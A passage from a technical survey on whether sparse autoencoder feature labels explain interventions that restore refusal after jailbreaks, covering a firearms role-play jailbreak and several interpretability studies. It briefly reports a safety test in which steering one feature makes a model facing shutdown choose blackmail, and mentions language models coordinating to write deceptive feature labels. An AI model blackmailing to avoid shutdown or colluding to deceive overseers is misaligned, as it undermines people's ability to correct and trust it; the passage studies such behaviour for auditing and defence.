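If a harm feature fires on a plain request but not on the jailbreak version, the change in wording may have pushed the feature's activation below the cutoff even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

### Labels from a narrow slice of text

The choice of example texts can mislead a labeller before any scoring begins. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined single neurons and directions in BERT, an early language model from Google. Within one dataset, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to share one simple idea, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to stand for a different idea. They attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

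Newer pipelines rely less on the strongest examples. Kim and colleagues, for instance, divide each feature's examples into four bands by strength and take five from each band. This shows more of how the feature behaves on the chosen texts, but those texts may still differ from the prompts a researcher wants to explain.

Kumar and Ahuja used SAEs trained on quite different texts. The Gemma SAEs were trained on the base model's activations (from before chat training) on web documents, code and scientific articles. Earlier work suggests that such SAEs transfer reasonably well to chat models. The Llama SAE was trained on a mixture that also included chats and examples of misaligned behaviour. In a footnote, Kumar and Ahuja report that Llama was significantly easier to interpret than Gemma-2. They attribute this to the chat data, which they say brought out more features relevant to conversations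 and jailbreaks.

They call this observation anecdotal, and the two models differ in more than their SAEs, so the training text may not be the only reason. The chat data also didn't make every feature clear. The puzzling #30002 comes from the Llama SAE, as do the layer-3 features labelled as being about newsletters and chemical companies, topics far removed from a role-play about firearms. Long, machine-written role-plays are probably rare in the texts people use to interpret features. A label may therefore describe a feature accurately on web pages but give little information about what it responds to in a jailbreak.

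Even with suitable texts, a feature may respond to a cue that merely accompanies the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examine features that researchers select by contrasting reasoning with other text. Their simplified mathematical analysis shows that sparsity pressure can preserve a stable cue and suppress the more varied behaviour that goes with it. They therefore propose inserting tokens into texts to see whether the tokens alone make a "reasoning" feature fire, and having a language model look for counterexamples. Harmful requests also contain typical words, so a feature selected by contrasting them with harmless requests could respond to those words rather than to harmfulness.

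### When models grade models

The standard procedure has no correct labels to check against, because nobody knows in advance what a feature represents. One language model writes the label and another, or the same one, grades it, so the grader may overlook the same pattern as the writer. Kim and colleagues call this a "self-referential loop". They also cite experiments by Lermen and colleagues (2025) in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, brings people back into the process.

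They tried it on 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also served as the scorer. Three interpretability researchers then spent about two hours each reading example texts, labels and scores. Each researcher assigned between 85 and 106 features by hand to one of five final categories. Classifiers trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

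| Category | Meaning | Share of all features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | the labels capture the pattern in the texts | 51%, 46%, 45% |
| Noisy Activation | the feature fires on texts with no coherent pattern | 43%, 45%, 46% |
| Missed Syntax | the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 0.4%, 7%, 5% |
| Missed Context | the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4%, 1%, 4% |
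| Incoherent Splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.3% |

By this count, about half of the features had good labels. Most of the failures came from the SAE, so a better labeller could not have fixed them. These shares are rough. One of the researchers behind DECODE, with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8, assigned reference categories to the 233 features that the experts had sorted by hand. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' manual decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference, and the classifiers' decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues consider this enough to identify the most common kind of failure, but not to diagnose individual features.

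They also sorted the features using thresholds on the automatic measurements alone. This method recognised only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. The reference set has unusually many ambiguous features, so thresholds may do better on the dictionary as a whole. Still, a respectable score is only weak evidence that a feature has a consistent meaning.

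Human readers also make errors. One expert habitually read the labels before the texts. The labels for feature 10361 suggested "missing", and the expert found few matches in the texts and marked the labels as inadequate. On a closer look, the expert found the pattern in different wording, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. Kim and colleagues recommend studying the texts before reading any label.

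### Splitting, absorption and composite features

Some faults don't show up when features are examined one at a time. In the DECODE study, feature 13143 fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Feature 13256 fired only on "state". Each label matched its feature's examples, and an expert noticed the odd boundary between the features only by comparing them.

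Researchers distinguish two ways a concept can be spread over several features. In splitting, several specific features in a larger SAE replace a general feature in a smaller one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, separate features covered the letters, the digits and the encoded ASCII characters in such text. In absorption, the general feature remains but does not fire where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words that start with L may fire on most such words but not on "lion", which has its own feature.

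Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a request for illegal firearms adds two perpendicular unit vectors to an activation, g for harmful requests in general and s for firearms. Two separate features would each fire at strength 1 and contribute 2 to the penalty ‖f‖₁. A single feature with the decoder direction (g + s)/√2 can produce the same sum by firing at √2, which contributes only 1.41. Because the SAE loses no accuracy, training may favour a firearms feature that also carries the general harm signal. The general harm feature would then not fire on requests for firearms, even though g is still present in the activation. A researcher who checks only whether that feature fires could wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the request as harmful.

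LOCA can find g despite absorption, because its search doesn't depend on whether a feature fires. But absorption can still make the explanation less clear. Patching along (g + s)/√2 changes both the general harm signal and the firearms signal, so a label that mentions only firearms would leave out half of what changed.

Leask and colleagues describe a related effect in larger dictionaries. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could use nine features, one per combination, and the same square would activate only one. To look for such composites, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

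Several of Kumar and Ahuja's labels also look composite. The label for #31126 combines the word "assistant" with harmful requests, and the label for #30002 combines an end-of-turn marker with harmless questions. If #30002 is a composite, the patch may have worked mainly through the part related to the marker. The label would then describe fairly well when the feature fires but mislead readers about why the patch restored refusal.

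Larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, one at a time, in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had lacked that information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information that similar features in the smaller SAE already captured. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose and recommend trying several. LOCA's explanation of the firearms jailbreak used one dictionary per layer, and a dictionary of another size could have given the search different directions and labels.

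### A second training run

Training an SAE starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations of Pythia-160M, a small research model, in the same order but with different seeds. They paired the features one to one to maximize their total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the features were shared. Even with nine SAEs, on average about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

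For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% of features were shared between seeds. Kumar and Ahuja used dictionaries of about that size for Llama-3.1-8B, though Paulo and Belrose took their activations from a feedforward component inside a layer, not from the residual stream. The result also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older design, found more than 90% of features shared between seeds, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design.

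Features that appear with only one seed can still have convincing labels. One feature in the Pythia SAE fired on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and its label had a detection score of 0.91. The feature matched to it in the second SAE fired on punctuation and short connecting words, and its label scored 0.46. Labels of widely shared features scored higher on average. Still, a good score shows that a feature is regular enough to describe, but doesn't show that another training run would find it.

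The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the reference, and 29% of those learned from 50 million did. Reconstruction was near the reference level with much less data, and label scores did not improve consistently with more data. Some paired features with only moderate similarity had unrelated labels. In one pair, one label described medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other described mathematical expressions, code and lists.

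Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report a more optimistic result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that models do have a fixed set of basic features, and that an SAE first finds the ones most common in its training text. If so, larger SAEs should keep the features that smaller ones found. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some general features disappeared as SAEs grew but came back in the largest ones, which suggests that splitting may be partly temporary.

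These tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, so the results may not apply to the activations of individual tokens in a chat model. The theory also predicts that SAEs learn rare features last. A rare concept that matters for one type of jailbreak could therefore be among the least reliable parts of an SAE's dictionary, particularly if its training data contained few jailbreaks.

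### Partly random dictionaries

If a high label score showed that an SAE had found the model's own concepts, an SAE that could not learn such concepts properly should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on SAEs with partly random components. One version fixes the decoder directions at random vectors, another fixes the activation patterns at random, and a third lets the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points.

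These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a given concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. Their reconstruction was somewhat worse, at 0.79 against 0.85.

An SAE with random decoder directions can still get good label scores because its encoder can learn when each feature should fire, and a model tends to produce similar activations for similar texts. The texts that trigger a feature may therefore have something obvious in common even if its decoder direction has no special role in the model. LOCA patches along decoder directions, and a good label is weaker evidence about these than about any other part of the SAE.

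Small differences between such scores are also hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. Two of its measures failed several checks, and the others varied more than expected when repeated on the same SAE. A gap of 0.03 might therefore reflect a real advantage of full training or mostly noise. Either way, the random SAEs score so close to the fully trained ones that an interpretability score of 0.9 cannot by itself establish that a feature is a concept the model uses.

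### What imperfect features can still show

These failures make some features more doubtful than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. This makes Paulo and Belrose's result considerably less worrying, because much of what changes from seed to seed seems to affect the model least.

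Even the unstable features were not pure noise, because together they lay in subspaces that recurred across seeds, although the individual features did not. Two SAEs can cover the same region of activation space with different sets of directions, as two maps can cover the same land with grids at different angles. In such a region, it may be true for every seed that the model uses something in the subspace, but true for only one seed that it uses a particular feature. In the firearms example, LOCA patched only one direction at each token.

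Explaining a single jailbreak requires less of a feature than supporting a general claim. Tian and colleagues point out that a harmful-request feature with poor sensitivity, meaning it misses many harmful requests, still offers insight into the inputs on which it fires. If it fires on the request in question and its label fits that request, the misses don't matter for this explanation, though they would matter to someone using the feature to monitor all harmful requests. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up activation space, without claiming that they are a complete list of what the model uses.

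Kumar and Ahuja allow that SAE directions may not be the best ones for explaining jailbreaks, and they look to newer methods that model concepts as curved surfaces. Researchers could fairly easily reduce some of the doubt about #30002 by checking whether the feature fires on new short questions, both harmful and harmless, and whether an SAE trained with another seed contains a similar direction. If the feature also fired after short harmful questions, researchers would have to remove "harmless" from its label, and its role in restoring refusal would be less puzzling.

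## Does knowing when a feature fires tell us what changing it will do?

Testing feature #30002 on new questions would show more precisely when it fires. Its role in refusal might still be unclear, because two features can fire on much the same text and have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe such a pair in *Circuits Updates*, a set of early results from Anthropic's interpretability team.

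Researchers asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Two features in similar middle layers fired on the same token of the question. Both responded most strongly to code that mentions green, and both directly promoted green-related words as the next token. A labeller with this information would probably call each one "green". But inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it as "Green".

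The two features feed different later features. The one that changed nothing feeds features for hex codes, the six-character codes web pages use for colours. The one that changed the answer feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". If this explanation is right, the hex feature should matter when the answer is a hex code. Goel and colleagues tested this by asking the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. The label "green" was accurate for both features, but it left out what the model used each one for.

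### Tracing what a feature feeds

These features come from transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. Instead of rebuilding an activation, a transcoder learns to imitate a feedforward component of the model, computing the component's output from its input by way of a sparse dictionary. This lets researchers calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the direct contribution at a single token is:

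$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here z_i is how strongly the earlier feature fires, d_i is its decoder direction, and e_j is the encoder vector of the later feature. Suppose the earlier feature fires at 2 and has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). A later feature with the encoder vector (1, 0.5) receives 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2, while one with the encoder vector (0.8, −0.6) receives 2 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0. The dot product of d_i and e_j, which researchers call a virtual weight, stays the same across prompts while the firing strength varies. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a virtual weight more broadly as the rate at which the later feature's input changes with the earlier feature's activation, with the attention patterns held fixed at their values for one prompt.

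A list of the largest virtual weights would include many connections that rarely matter, because two features can have a large weight between them and never fire on the same text. Goel and colleagues therefore rank connections by TWERA, short for "target-weighted expected residual attribution", which scores pairs of features higher if they often fire together. But *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that TWERA can differ considerably from the transcoder's own weights and depends on the texts used to count joint firing. If those texts contain few long role-plays, TWERA could underrate a connection that matters mainly in jailbreaks.

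To test whether downstream connections help in general, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score for each group is the correct feature's rank minus one, divided by the number of features minus one. A score of 0 means the correct feature was ranked first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

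| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, plus the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts, plus its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top examples, the usual basis for a label, Opus did little better than guessing. Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens, but the best score is still far from 0. In a group of five, it is equivalent to ranking the correct feature between second and third on average. Goel and colleagues also chose groups of features that would look alike, which makes the standard descriptions seem less useful than they would be for randomly chosen features. With ten groups, differences of this size are suggestive at best, and the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

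Sometimes downstream features are mainly useful for prompting a reader to look at the examples again. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to concern blue. One of them fed features for the red, green and blue channels of a screen, which helped Goel and colleagues see that its top examples were about the three colours as a group. Only the feature that fed into naming blue changed the answer.

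They also used the method in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to be about "desperation", but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on it, while the others fed features about describing it. Steering along that feature made the model choose blackmail, and steering along the others had no effect. An auditor who monitored all the "desperation" features equally would have spent most of their effort on features that don't cause the behaviour.

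### What activation data leave open

Better labels would have helped in these examples, so it is tempting to think that enough examples would eventually reveal what a feature does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this is generally not so. They define the effect of a small intervention, which they call its attribution, as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

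H is the model's activation on a prompt, and F(H) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to the activation, and the gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. The formula multiplies these two for each prompt, and 𝔼 denotes the average over prompts.

LOCA's score is this quantity for one prompt and one patch, with the KL divergence as the output, so only the labels of the features it selects are based on activation data.

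Activation data, in Guo and colleagues' sense, are the activations and outputs that a researcher records on ordinary prompts without changing anything. Suppose two prompts have activations (2, 1) and (4, 1) and outputs 1 and 2, and the researcher wants to know what adding (0, 1) to the activations would do. The output could be half the first number, in which case adding (0, 1) does nothing. A second rule adds to this three times the amount by which the second number exceeds 1. It fits the data equally well, because the second number is exactly 1 on both prompts, but under this rule adding (0, 1) raises the output by 3. If the 3 is replaced with −3, the rule still fits, but adding (0, 1) lowers the output by 3. Any correlation, average or label based on these two prompts would be the same under all three rules, so the researcher cannot use it to tell which effect will occur.

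The general proof, Proposition 1 in the paper, works the same way:

1. Take the differences between all the activations that occur, and let V be the space they span. In the example, V is the horizontal direction.
2. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V, and add the term ζ · (x − x₁) to the model's response F, where x₁ is one of the observed activations.
3. This term is zero at every observed activation, so the data stay exactly as they were.
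4. The effect of the intervention, however, shifts by ζ · ū, where ū is the average change that the intervention makes.
5. If any part of ū lies outside V, scaling ζ can make the effect any number at all, positive or negative.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, interventions nearly always changed activations in directions outside V. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while a single token's activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584. For steering, the median share of the change that lay outside V was above 99.9% in all four models they tested. Larger groups would have covered more directions, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the share would be the same for all possible prompts. The result also limits only what can be learned by observation, since anyone with the model's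 weights can compute the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt.

Observations can be misleading even along directions that do vary. Suppose a signal always appears at equal strength in two places, but only the second affects the output. The signal in the first place predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it there does nothing. Guo and colleagues give a formula that divides the error in predicting an intervention's effect from observations into three parts. One part arises when the measurement and the intervention involve different components, as with the duplicated signal. Another arises when the trend across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. The third arises when an intervention's size varies across prompts, as in ablation, and the prompts with the largest changes are unusually sensitive or insensitive to them.

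They tested how well each kind of evidence predicts the effects of real interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks that included naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. The gradient prediction used the attribution formula, and the observational prediction used a linear probe, which is a regression of the output on the strength of the activation along the feature's direction at the last token. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

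The probe seems to do worse than a coin toss because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, and many of the ablated features never fired there, so it predicted no change. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the prediction was zero or nearly zero in 29% to 37% of cases. Across the four models, the probe's prediction had the opposite sign to the gradient's in only 11% to 24% of cases. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over positions. These mostly picked up the features that the last-token probe missed, but still overstated the effects overall.

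In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey with "Turkish" with a probability of about 35%. Ablating the feature ranked first by association barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%, even though the first ablation moved the activation four times as far. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

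Gradients also have limits, because they describe the effect of small changes. When the team steered by up to a feature's strongest recorded activation, the gradient still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the features selected by their main method. At five times that distance, the prediction was off by more than half its size for 65% to 74% of them. None of the tasks involved refusal, and the main sample for Llama had only 23 feature-task pairs.

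Given this result, #30002 could be correctly labeled a "harmless questions" feature and still promote refusal, because the texts that make a feature fire don't determine the direction of its effect. Real prompts differ from each other along many directions at once, while LOCA's patch moved the activation along just one. The label could still be wrong, but the restored refusal isn't enough to prove that it is.

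### Features that read and features that write

Knowing when an SAE feature fires doesn't necessarily tell us what changing it will do, because the two depend on different vectors. The feature's encoder vector determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the SAE's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that either can be easy to interpret when the other isn't. A label based on top examples describes when the feature fires, while steering and LOCA's patches act along its decoder direction.

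*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures when a feature fires separately from what changing it does. The paper starts with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into logits, the raw scores from which it computes each token's probability. The 20 tokens that score highest are the ones the feature would promote most if its direction went straight to the output.

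The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues steer strongly along the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes the listed tokens:

$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

In this formula, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, r is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, and p is that token's probability. A score near 1 means the feature makes the model output one of the listed tokens almost regardless of context.

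A layer-8 feature in Gemma-2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Moderate steering did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature records what the model has just read. A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a well-chosen strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

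Arad and colleagues call these input features and output features. In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in between tended to score low on both, which suggests they perform intermediate computation that neither list of tokens captures.

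The distinction matters in practice, though less than the headline figure suggests. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, after they removed features with low output scores. Their baseline is the pair of scores originally published with AxBench, 0.191 and 0.140 for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Their own unfiltered test already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Filtering raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, so the filter improved the scores by about 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers.

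Liu and Deng found an even clearer division in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Kumar and Ahuja's firearms example. They checked whether features' encoder and decoder vectors pick out a coherent group of tokens, such as spelling variants of one word. In the early layers, the encoder vectors often did but the decoder vectors almost never did, while by the last layer more than half of the decoder vectors did. They also ablated features with coherent output tokens and compared each with a matched control, a feature of the same size that fired at the same position but had no such tokens. Ablating the feature with coherent output tokens had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Even so, the effect of removing a feature with an obvious meaning can depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho,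 Wu and colleagues (2026) report that in one family of SAEs, the model largely compensated for the loss of features that respond to a single word.

If Liu and Deng's pattern holds for the SAE that Kumar and Ahuja used, a label for a layer-3 feature such as #30002 mostly describes what activates the feature, and the feature's decoder direction is unlikely to promote any recognisable word. The feature's influence on the reply also has to pass through attention, because the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt, which comes after the end-of-turn marker.

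Liu and Deng describe two ways this can happen without the feature representing any word. When a feature writes to a token's activation, it can change which earlier tokens that position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it. A feature at an end-of-turn marker might make the last tokens of the template collect more information from that marker. This is only a guess about #30002, but if it is right, the topic in the feature's label is largely irrelevant to why the patch worked.

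### The same feature in different contexts

A feature's effect can also change from one prompt to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ablates the same feature in up to 64 contexts and records the changes in all tokens' logits as one vector per context. If the feature always had the same effect, these vectors would all point the same way, and the average cosine between them would be close to 1. They could also spread over a few shared directions, or scatter with no simple pattern.

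Ablating a feature always subtracts the same decoder direction, scaled by how strongly the feature fires. But later layers process this change together with the rest of the prompt, so subtracting the same direction can have quite different effects on the output from prompt to prompt.

Hoang and colleagues expected the variation to depend on the feature's role, which they describe with two terms from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. A feature for Paris may be relevant to both a question about the capital of France and a comparison of tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output should change even though its function stays the same.

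They studied three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They found value-like features through an automated search for features that control which country the model assigns to a city. They selected pointer-like features that fired in at least 90% of the examples of one of four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying from a random word list or applying a rule about made-up creatures. One of these tasks, translating single words, also draws on the model's stored knowledge.

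The table adds up the results for the three SAEs. It leaves out 8,750 value-like features that had measurable effects in fewer than eight contexts. It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task that selected it.

| Pattern of effects across contexts | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few shared dimensions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
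| Other simple patterns | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Scattered | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| No pattern supported by the tests | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

Features with a single consistent effect were rare in both groups. In the second row, value-like effects shared a few dimensions much more often than those in the other group, at rates between 14% and 36% depending on the SAE. For instance, removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another. Most features in each group fit none of the patterns, so the results show more clearly what is uncommon than what is typical.

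Pointer-like features can be essential to a task even though they don't push the output in any fixed direction. Hoang and colleagues removed each task's features together and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing 20 random sets, matched for size, frequency and strength. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more in all twelve combinations of task and SAE. In one task, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similar random ones left it at about 94%.

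This is a reason to be careful about reusing the result of one patch. Raising #30002 helped in one prompt, at one token, after four other changes, and the same patch might do something else in another jailbreak. But Hoang and colleagues' measure is stricter than a study of refusal needs. It covers every token in the vocabulary, while LOCA is mostly sensitive to the tokens that are likely to begin a reply. A feature could raise the logit of "I" in every context and still count as scattered because its effects on thousands of other tokens vary. Their study also covers only one layer of one small model, and its prompts are much more regular than jailbreaks.

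### Four jailbreaks that ablation did not stop

LOCA sometimes restores refusal by changing features whose labels make no sense. Features can also look relevant to a jailbreak even though removing them doesn't restore refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports four such failures in Llama-2-7B-chat.

Wagle and colleagues paired 30 attack prompts with harmless prompts, usually on a related topic. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, a network in which the nodes are active transcoder features and the links are the estimated contributions between them. They called a feature "emerged" if it was active on the attack but had no counterpart in the harmless prompt's graph. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. For each of those four, they set the three most strongly emerging features to zero and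 checked the reply for refusal language, but found none.

They offer several reasons. The three features carried only about 15% of the total activation of the emerged features, and other features may have made up for the loss. They also acknowledge that they selected features by activation, and that a feature can fire strongly but contribute little to the output, which is the gap Guo and colleagues measured. The 15% figure cannot explain every case, because in one of the four attacks Wagle and colleagues counted only three emerged features, so the ablation should have removed all of them.

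The choice of comparison may matter more. Kumar and Ahuja compare a jailbreak with the same request in a form the model refused, while Wagle and colleagues compare it with a harmless prompt. A feature found through the second comparison may simply represent the harmful topic. Removing it could make the model represent the request as less harmful, so there would be little reason to expect a refusal. Ablation can also only remove a signal, while LOCA can strengthen one that the jailbreak has weakened, as it did with the feature for "assistant" after harmful requests.

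The experiment also had technical problems. The main graphs cover only the first six of the model's 32 layers, although the refusal direction has most of its influence in the middle layers. Some of the transcoders for those six layers were poor. The one for layer 3 accounted for only 21% of the variation it should have reproduced, and the one for layer 5 for 44%. The experiment also cut replies off after ten tokens, which is not always enough to tell a refusal from a successful attack. One attack classed as successful produced a reply that opened like a refusal and only later turned to technical content.

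Even without these problems, four cases would show very little. A method that restored refusal in half of all jailbreaks would still fail in all four cases about 6% of the time, and one that worked in a quarter of them would do so about 32% of the time. All four successful attacks also used the same basic strategy, moving from a harmless topic to a related harmful one, so they provide almost no evidence about role-plays like the one in the firearms example. Wagle and colleagues state in their abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness, but these four failures are the only interventions on jailbreaks they report. Because they did not test the same attacks using features with a large predicted effect, we cannot tell whether they chose the wrong features or whether ablating any three features at those layers would have failed.

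## Can an intervention work for a reason other than the labelled concept?

Wagle and colleagues' ablations failed to restore refusal. When a patch does restore it, the effect is real, but the labelled concept may play no part in causing it. A patch along a feature's direction changes more than that feature, and researchers have found several ways these other changes can produce the effect.

### What a patch changes besides the feature

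LOCA changes an activation's strength along a feature's decoder direction (its projection). The feature's label usually describes when the feature fires, which depends on the encoder. The activation can be strong along the decoder direction even when the feature doesn't fire, because another feature's direction can point partly the same way.

Suppose a dictionary has two features with decoder directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = 5v₂ = (3, 4). An encoder with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) gives 0 for feature 1 and 5 for feature 2, which reconstructs h exactly. Feature 1 is inactive, but h still has a strength of 3 along v₁, all of it due to feature 2. If the matching activation on the refused request has a strength of 1 along v₁, the patch changes h to (1, 4). This lowers the strength along v₂ from 5 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8.

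A researcher would record this patch as a change of −2 along feature 1 and look up that feature's label, even though feature 1 never fired. If later layers respond to the strength along v₂, the label of feature 2 would be more relevant. Running the encoder again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the encoder still returns 0 and 5 for the patched activation.

Moving an activation by some amount along one direction changes its strength along another by that amount times the cosine between the two directions. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 of the 131,072 directions in its SAE can all be perpendicular to one another. Most of the cosines may be small, but each patch slightly changes the strength along thousands of other directions. LOCA corrects for overlap only among the directions it has selected at the same token.

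For the firearms jailbreak, Kumar and Ahuja list changes in strength measured by projection, but not whether the features fired. If a feature fires on the refused request but not on the jailbreak, its label at least describes something that differed between the prompts. If it fires on neither, its label probably describes neither prompt, although absorption can also keep a feature from firing when its concept is present. Another check is to patch only along the part of v₁ perpendicular to v₂, here the direction (0.8, −0.6), which leaves the strength along v₂ at 5. If refusal no longer returns, the effect depended on what the two directions share.

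One could object that the patch wasn't a clean intervention on feature 1. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show the risk in this reply with an invented dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well. If she accepts only the actions that fit her prediction as interventions on B, no experiment can prove her wrong.

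Concept labels can become unfalsifiable in the same way. Suppose a researcher accepts that a patch changed "harmful requests" because it restored refusal, but blames side effects when a patch to "harmless questions" also restores refusal. No result could then count against either label. To avoid this, researchers have to decide before the experiment what counts as changing the concept. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful sciences often rely on such restrictions without stating them.

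### Dormant pathways

Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching to steering partly because they expect patched activations to stay within the range the model normally produces. Copying a whole activation guarantees that the result occurs on some prompt, but copying only its strength along a single direction may produce an activation that doesn't occur on any prompt.

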